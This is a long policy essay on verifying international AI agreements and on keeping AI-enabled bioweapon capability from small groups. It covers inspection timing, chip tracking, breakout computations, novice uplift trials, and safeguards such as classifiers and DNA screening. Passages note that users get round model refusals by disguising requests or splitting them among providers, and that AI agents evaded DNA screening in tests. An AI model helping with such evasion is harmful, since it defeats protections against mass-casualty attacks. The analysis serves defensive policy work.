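Breakout time is the time the violator needs to get from the first forbidden step to the forbidden capability. If it is six months, and he starts the day after the annual inspection, he will finish about six months before the inspectors return. Their 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation was enough to deter the ordinary government, but it is useless against him because the inspection comes too late. More frequent inspections work better, even if each is less thorough, because they can catch him while other governments still have the two months they need to agree on a response and carry it out.

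| Inspections | Chance of finding the violation within a year | Chance of finding it in time to stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 90% chance each | 90% | 0% |
| Monthly, 20% chance each | 93% | 59% |
| Monthly, 50% chance each | over 99.9% | 94% |

In this example, governments need two months to respond, so the first four monthly visits come early enough for them to act. If they needed five months, only the first visit would be early enough, and the chance of detecting the violation in time would fall from 94 per cent to 50 per cent. Agreeing on a response beforehand may therefore help more than hiring better inspectors.

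A high chance of failure may deter even a fanatic, because he wants his project to succeed, but a patient one can try again. If other governments have a 94 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 46 per cent. An ordinary violator works slowly and secretly to avoid punishment, but a leader who ignores punishment has less reason to hide and can expel the inspectors and hurry. The expulsion would alert other governments within a day, and the outcome would then depend entirely on their response.

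Fast detection is useful between ordinary governments too. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even impatient governments can sustain cooperation if they can detect and respond to cheating quickly, since the cheater's advantage is then brief. Inspections also let an honest government show that it is keeping its word, which reassures nervous rivals.

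### What nuclear inspectors count and time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, is a common model for AI inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with the needs of AI governance.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity" and the conversion time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts. The amounts and conversion times below come from the IAEA's current safeguards glossary, and the last column gives the agency's traditional goals for how soon inspectors should notice a loss.

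| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

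*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The match is loose, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. The conversion times are cautious in one respect, because they assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They leave out the time for moving the material and assembling the bomb.

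If inspectors took as long to detect a violation as a state needed to build a bomb, governments would have no time to respond before the bomb was built. Detection goals based on that timing make sense if the prospect of getting caught deters the state, or if governments can still deal with it after it has built a bomb. Both assumptions are reasonable for most states, since a country with one untested bomb is dangerous but cannot dominate the world. However, a leader with superintelligence might be able to dominate the world, which would leave governments unable to respond afterward.

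The IAEA cannot stop violations itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council and leaves the response to governments. A history by the US Department of Energy (2021) lists the IAEA's reports on Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. Inspectors had visited Iraq's declared sites for years, but they uncovered its secret weapons programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. The warning about North Korea came early enough for governments to act. Negotiations froze part of the programme for several years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

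Hidden sites are the hardest part of the agency's work. As Harack and colleagues explain, a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that no secret team exists. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states under its fuller inspection rules. For nearly all the others, it could vouch only for declared material.

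### Six ways to watch AI chips

Most proposals for AI inspections focus on specialised chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and inspectors can count chips but not algorithms.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation by itself: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Together, these would show whether declared data centres were doing what their owners claimed and whether anyone was running undeclared ones.

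Baker and colleagues do not specify how often checks should happen. They are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so monthly checks might be frequent enough. But a violator will choose the route that inspectors are least likely to detect. If they have a 95 per cent chance of noticing misuse of a declared data centre and a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, he will build a hidden one.

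Verification methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. They suit large projects best, because it would be hard to keep so many people quiet. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. A fanatical government could use a much smaller team of believers, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its weapons, and AI that writes code makes this more practical. But the project's builders, electricians and chip suppliers might not share the team's beliefs, and any of them could reveal the project.

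The technical layers of verification are less ready. Engineers still have to develop tamper-proof enclosures and reliable ways to infer from data traffic or power use what a group of chips has computed. Until they do, a determined state could probably get around the verification devices.

Baker and colleagues leave enforcement to governments, with options ranging from sanctions to military attack. They write that these would "ideally be effective deterrents and thus never carried out", but that can only happen if the violator fears punishment. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest asking for clarification, then investigating, then demanding closer inspection or a temporary pause. This is a sensible way to avoid punishing an innocent government, but a guilty one could use each step to gain time.

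Chips that block forbidden work would be effective whether or not their owner feared punishment. They would respond as soon as they detected a violation, without waiting for a government to decide. But they would work only if the owner could not remove the restriction, and Baker and colleagues think existing chip security is probably hackable.

### Secrecy and delay

Harack and colleagues, many of them at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

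Under Harack and colleagues' main scheme, equipment in each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it. The owner would later supply the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing this way today, but that a few years of serious effort could make it possible. New equipment outside the chips might take only several months to design and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because new chips would have to replace the old ones.

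Owners would often want a long delay between doing the work and having it checked, because old secrets are less damaging to reveal. A delayed check can still deter an ordinary government, which fears later punishment. But if a leader ignores penalties and needs six months to break out, a three-month delay uses up half the time available to stop them before anyone has looked at the evidence.

Secrecy about location creates a similar problem. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could keep some chips in shipping containers and move them to undisclosed places, while sensors continued to report what the chips were doing. Other governments might then detect a violation but not know where to strike. As one remedy, they consider using the containers only to run finished models and keeping all major development in large data centres at known addresses. A state that left the agreement would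 then risk an attack on its development work.

### An agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further than either of these proposals. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips at a monitored site.

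Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the monitored chips, so they might detect a forbidden training run there within days. Forbidden research would probably take longer to detect, since the evidence would come from interviews, whistleblowers and spies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for this harder task, some aimed at covert projects. The halt would also require that governments find the chips companies already own and that engineers develop more tamper-resistant monitoring.

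The members would enforce the agreement themselves, first through diplomacy and sanctions, then by disrupting the violator's project if necessary. Under one clause, unauthorised development beyond the limits would automatically count as an attempt to build superintelligence, which could save governments months of arguing over what the violator had intended.

### How quickly a violator could break out

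Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A violator with more chips could pass this limit within days but might not gain anything dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train superintelligence, so the table also includes a run a hundred times larger. The last column shows how long that larger run would take after two more years of better algorithms, assuming that the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

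| H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Same result as 10²⁶, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | 44 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years | 8.5 months |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months | 26 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 2.6 days |

If the larger run was enough for breakout, a violator with 10,000 hidden chips would need nearly eight months to achieve it. Governments that took two months to respond would have more than five months to detect the violation. Two years later, the violator would need only 26 days, so the same two-month response would come too late even if governments detected the violation on the first day.

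Inspectors could easily overlook ten thousand chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so inspectors could trace more than 99 per cent of one year's production and still miss that many. A violator might hide them under the sea, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it unclear whether that would be practical at the scale needed to train a leading model. Few companies have experience building underwater, and any of their employees might inform on the project. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state might prefer to build underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility.

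Algorithms can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could shorten breakout time even if no chips were moved, which is the main reason they want to restrict research.

Automated AI research could shorten it further while the violation was under way. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as they have historically, the computing needed for a given result would fall threefold about every five weeks. After six months it would have fallen 243-fold, so a result that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²³, which is below the limit in the draft agreement. Progress might well be slower, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a hidden project would have relatively few.

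Scher and colleagues accept that leaving existing chips in use may make breakout too quick. If governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in use to keep the benefits of current AI and make the agreement easier to accept. They are optimistic that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states. Their choice seems reasonable if every likely violator fears penalties. If one doesn't, dismantling the chips would help far more than better inspections, because it would give other governments years to act.

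### Can outsiders see progress at all?

Without a treaty, governments have to judge a rival's progress mostly through spying. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons they may misjudge it.

Spies can count chips and data centres, but these counts are a poor measure of AI progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts too quick to interpret, and development is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who can see how far a rival has got may be able to steal its methods.

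A government could miss a real breakthrough or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States attacks because it thinks China is surging ahead. If both sides know that such mistakes are likely, each may want to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility into rivals' work is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their sabotage plan. They also expect automated research to move slowly enough for rivals to notice it, and they expect the threat of sabotage to get inspectors into laboratories.

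Supporters of deterring forbidden AI projects by threatening sabotage are right that abandoning their plan would not make China's laboratories any easier to see. But their plan needs good visibility more than most, because it asks governments to attack based on what they see. In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that using this threat to win inspections is circular. A government is supposed to gain access by threatening to sabotage forbidden projects, but without that access it may not know which projects are forbidden. It would have to threaten something else, and a leader who does not fear such threats would keep his laboratories closed.

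A government's refusal to admit inspectors would be only weak evidence that it was breaking the rules. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned to attack his regime. A government with a harmless AI programme might refuse inspections for the same reason.

### Acting against a nuclear-armed state, or one outside the agreement

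Finding a violation in time is useful only if other governments then act and their action works. Suppose inspectors have a 94 per cent chance of finding a violation in time, governments have a 90 per cent chance of acting on the warning, and the action has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of stopping the violator is then 0.94 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68 per cent. If the violator has nuclear weapons and seems ready to use them, the chance that governments act might be only 30 per cent, which would lower the chance of success overall to about 23 per cent. Perfect inspections would raise that overall chance only to 24 per cent.

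International institutions are weakest when the violator is a major nuclear power. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has nuclear weapons and can veto action against itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge, so no higher authority could overrule either country if it broke the agreement. The other country could impose sanctions, attempt sabotage or resume its own development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Ending the agreement would restart the race, with all its dangers.

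Arranging the response before anyone breaks the agreement would be safer, because no one would then have to threaten a nuclear power in the middle of a crisis. The parties could fit chips with licences that expire unless other countries renew them, or put the most powerful data centres on neutral territory, so that a state that left the agreement would also lose its computing power. But a government will hesitate to let a rival switch off its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step, which protects against abuse, but the violator must not have a veto. A violator might also seize chips on its own territory and try to break the licensing locks.

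A state outside the agreement has accepted no inspections, so other governments would depend on satellites, spies and defectors to monitor it. Their main advantage is that it may have few chips. The draft agreement would allow only members to own AI chips or the equipment for making them, and a country without either would face a long breakout time. This restriction would hold back a government that does not fear punishment about as well as one that does, provided that suppliers and customs officers enforced it.

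The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons anyway. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty lets members leave on three months' notice. A government planning to break out of an AI agreement could similarly join, build up its data centres under inspection, and then leave with its chips. The agreement would need to limit how many chips each member could keep at home, or a short notice period could give that government a head start.

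### Where international talks stand

No government has agreed to anything like these inspections. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026) mainly concerns economic growth, industry and jobs, and members support its objectives voluntarily. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers does address verification. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief covers independent checks on how developers train their systems, what the systems can do and whether safety tests were done properly.

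On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Komersant Ukrainian's *Media outlets have reported on the venue for the 2027 G20 summit* (2026) says the summit will be in Manchester. Burnham wants to use the year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could range from company audits to foreign inspectors in data centres, and only something close to foreign inspectors would reveal a government's secret project.

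Earlier weapons treaties are mixed precedents for settling verification first. Harack and colleagues note that governments spent decades on verification before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that believed superintelligence could bring world domination would presumably insist on inspections.

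A compact without verification could still be useful. It might establish which activities alarm other countries, and regular accident reports could give cautious governments a shared understanding of the danger. But promises alone are weak evidence of a leader's intentions, because one who planned to race regardless could sign them. Harack and colleagues estimate that five years of serious work would make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. On that timeline, a programme that began at the Manchester summit would finish around 2032.

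## Small groups with AI, and keeping capability out of their reach

Inspections work best for monitoring governments with large data centres. A small group that wants to kill many people can use an existing AI instead of building one, and it may look like any other customer. A government also can't threaten people it has never heard of. The main protection so far has been that very few of the people who would like to commit mass murder know how to do it, and AI could help more of them learn.

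### Why the number of capable people matters

Suppose N people are capable of an attack, and each has a chance r of attempting one in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is

1 − (1 − r)^N

The table shows what happens when r is one in a million.

| People capable | Chance of an attempt in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
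| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the value of r, the chance that a capable person attempts an attack in a given year. One in a million is probably too high, since it would mean about 8,000 attempts a year if everyone on Earth were capable. But even if r were one in 100 million, ten million capable people would create a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one attempt each year. That figure assumes people decide entirely independently. In fact, attackers copy one another and pick up the same creeds online, so attempts would come in clusters, with more quiet years in between.

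In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Most people would never use such a bomb, but he doubted that civilisation could survive the few who would. He called them the "apocalyptic residual", meaning people who would act to destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Fanatical and omnicidal actors both belong to this group.

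Anthropic's Dario Amodei applied a similar idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The essay warns that AI could separate the skill to do great harm from the stability that usually comes with it. Someone able to make a biological weapon has probably spent years in training and has a career and a good deal to lose. A person who wants to kill strangers at random is usually less disciplined and lacks the skill, but AI might give that person an expert's ability.

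Skill has tended to go with stability, so the people who become capable of an attack through AI are more worrying than their number alone suggests. If 100,000 specialists each had a one in 100 million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance that any of them did so that year would be 0.1 per cent. If AI then made a million other people capable, each with a one in a million chance, the total would rise to about 63 per cent, nearly all of it from the newcomers. But the link between skill and stability was never perfect. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, and the FBI blamed a government scientist for the 2001 anthrax letters.

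An attempt may also fail. If only one attempt in fifty succeeded, the yearly chance that at least one of a million capable people would carry out a successful attack would be about 2 per cent instead of 63. The danger therefore depends on how many people AI enables to attempt an attack and how likely it makes them to succeed.

### What AI has done for novices

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. AI models can answer difficult biology questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. But a novice would still have to ask the right questions, understand the answers and put them into practice.

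AI helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores existed, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

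Planning an attack involves more than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attackers, mostly lone men with $7,500 to spend. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some had an unreleased AI model from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

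The model made no material difference to the biological plans. It materially improved only the plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, and it passed a second test after Amazon changed its training and filters. To count, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans, so smaller benefits would not have counted. The experts worked in two panels, and the more pessimistic panel put the average chance of an AI-assisted biological plan causing at least 100 casualties at 2.6 per cent. This figure is a judgement about written plans that nobody tested.

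The best evidence about practical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus, and had to work out the methods themselves.

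Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the forecasters and biology experts they surveyed beforehand had expected about 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

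AI may have helped despite this result. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest disadvantage to a 2.6-fold advantage. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Five novices completed the core tasks without AI, which is a little disturbing, although Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory.

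*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory with a similar result. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure. Four of the five with AI succeeded within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. The trial was far too small to prove anything, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

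### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the records of the eight-week trial and found a cause of novices' difficulties besides their apparent lack of practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at one task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt.

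Twelve people in the AI group completed that task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29, so bad advice may explain much of what had looked like clumsiness. But the 29 may have been the most able participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than these figures suggest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025.

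No comparable public trial appears to have tested the newest models on practical work, and the developers' own assessments have become more worrying. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It lists no such trial by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Anthropic might gain from making its product sound powerful, but it was also turning away paying customers at the time.

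People with some training may be a bigger concern than complete novices because they can spot bad advice and already know how to work in a laboratory. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can help experts test far more designs than before, and can run specialised biological software for people who could not use it themselves. Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, so both may have studied the people AI helps least.

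### The case that AI changes little

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that outsiders overestimate how far materials and written instructions can take a weapons programme. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. A programme also needs good management, so that specialists share what they know and stay long enough to solve problems together. Even well-funded governments struggled to provide this. Aum also had money and scientists, but its attempts to spread disease failed.

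AI removes some of these barriers more easily than others. It can explain a method, but it can't physically do the laboratory work or obtain restricted materials. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, the stages at which a real attacker might attract attention. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds mixed evidence that AI helps with laboratory work and considers a lack of practical skill a significant barrier for non-experts.

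SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. At that rate, more than a million people in the United States alone would acquire some laboratory skill in a decade.

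These figures show that basic skills are common, but most students learn them from teachers in working laboratories. The main dispute is whether basic skills are enough for a mass killing, and the published trials don't settle it. They give no sign that the AI of 2025 turned ordinary people into capable attackers. The sceptics' argument is weaker when a trained person has most of the skills and needs help with the rest, or when AI lets someone do without a team.

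### Refusing requests and checking users

According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), denying access to information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which others have to deter. Denial works by prevention, so it does not depend on the attacker fearing death.

AI companies control the most direct source of help for small groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have published frameworks that link a model's release to tests of what it can do. The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier detects one, a less capable model answers instead.

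When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that this became a running joke, with one observer complaining that the model would not explain how babies are made. In August Anthropic retrained its classifiers, which reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. It still blocked much professional research in fields such as virology and drug design, because the same work can be used for medicine or weapons.

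The American government has intervened too. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, it switched off Fable 5 for a few weeks in June and was keeping OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under controlled release in early July.

Refusals do not reliably stop people from getting dangerous information. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses from 2025 models, despite the safeguards. A determined user can disguise a request as ordinary research or split it among different companies' models, so the weakest company's safeguards matter more than the strongest's.

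A company that verifies its users can restrict strangers while giving scientists more access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September model describes two versions with different safeguards, one of them for general use. The company also has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive access. But a scientist who passes every check can still be dangerous. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases that the company disclosed in September, all involving scientists. Vetting also lets a private company decide who may use the best tools in biology, and a student or a researcher in a poor country may struggle to qualify.

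Watching users for signs of bad intent also flags many innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose ten million people ask an AI about biology in a year and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that flags 99 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else will probably catch all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. This may be acceptable if the only consequence is a weaker answer. But if the company reports everyone it flags to the police, they will have about a thousand innocent people to investigate for each attacker.

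### Guarding the models, the chips and the DNA

None of these safeguards helps if an attacker has a copy of the model. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and usually remove its safeguards. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want companies to protect weights, including from their own staff, the way governments protect sensitive weapons information.

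Guarding model weights slows research, since employees have to work with tighter access and more monitoring. It is also harder than guarding uranium, because a thief can copy weights without removing them, and recovering the stolen copy later doesn't undo the theft. Good security will probably keep out a small group acting alone, but it is less likely to keep out a major government's spies, and weights that a government steals may leak again.

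Hendrycks and colleagues also propose tracking every advanced AI chip. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, though trustworthy buyers could skip the licence if they reported each resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. They would witness the destruction of chips that owners declared obsolete. A chip could estimate its location from the delay in signals to several known points. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. A smuggled chip could then switch itself off.

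Chip controls can stop a small group from training a leading model, which it could hardly afford anyway. They do much less to stop the group from running one, because that takes far fewer chips than training, and the group can rent them by the hour. So cloud companies would also have to check their customers. Like the checks on AI users, this means collecting information about many innocent people. A government that can switch off chips remotely could also use that power against its critics.

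Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a more targeted control. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known pathogen sequences and check the buyer's identity. This works whichever AI model the buyer has used, and it affects far fewer people than monitoring chatbots. But Gounder finds gaps in American screening and in the federal rules on risky research, and attackers would look for suppliers who don't screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on a set of tasks that included evading screening. The main drawbacks of screening are some delay and expense and less commercial secrecy, which seem small beside the possible harm.

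### How long denial lasts

An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Once a developer releases one, no company can refuse a request or close an account, and nobody can recall the copies. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

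If these gaps hold, safeguards on closed models delay the spread of a new capability by months. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models had matched the general ability Fable 5 showed in June by December. They might still lag in biology, where a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. General benchmarks would not reveal such a lag, and Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmarks are no longer informative either.

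Falling costs also make it harder to keep AI capability out of small groups' reach. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a project that needs $100,000 worth of AI use today would cost about $7,700 in a year and less than $600 in two. Training becomes cheaper too. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year, the historical rate mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only about 120 four years from now, too small a purchase to trigger controls aimed at large ones.

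A short delay is worth having for what can be done in the meantime, because delay alone lowers the risk only temporarily. Suppose a new model would make a million people capable of an attack, and each has a one in a million chance of attempting one in any year. Keeping the model from them for three months lowers the chance of at least one attempt in the first year from 63 to 53 per cent, and six months lowers it to 39 per cent. In the second year the chance is back at 63 per cent.

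In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that society should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that some capabilities are too dangerous to let spread at all. But their controls can prevent that spread only if the developers of open-weight models cooperate, and the leading developers of these models are currently in China.

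### Making attacks do less harm

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controls on AI itself become less practical as more people are able to develop it. They want societies to get better at avoiding, resisting and recovering from harmful uses of AI. Against disease, this could mean cleaner indoor air, stockpiles of good masks, routine testing of sewage for new pathogens, and factories ready to make vaccines quickly. Against cyberattacks, it could mean fixing software flaws before attackers find them, and keeping backups and manual controls for power and water.

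Such measures don't require anyone to know who the attackers are or what they want, or to read private conversations. They also help against natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and ordinary criminals, so they would be worth the money even if AI proved little use to terrorists. If defences prevented 90 per cent of attempts from causing mass deaths, the yearly chance of a successful attack in the example would fall from 63 to about 9.5 per cent, and it would stay there after the model had spread.

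The main objection is that attackers often have the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a pathogen can spread much faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and that many viruses still have no cure. A power company may run old software for decades because updating it would interrupt the supply or because the software's maker has closed. They contrast this with the Chrome browser, which its developer can fix quickly for everyone. They favour wide access to technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and tight control of those that help attackers more.

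This argument is stronger for vaccines than for masks and clean air, because masks and clean air work even against a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The length of the delay also matters. A software company may fix a newly discovered flaw within six months, but three months is not long enough to refit the ventilation of a country's hospitals and schools. Governments would have to begin that work before they knew which capability would spread next, and they tend to spend heavily on epidemics only after suffering one.

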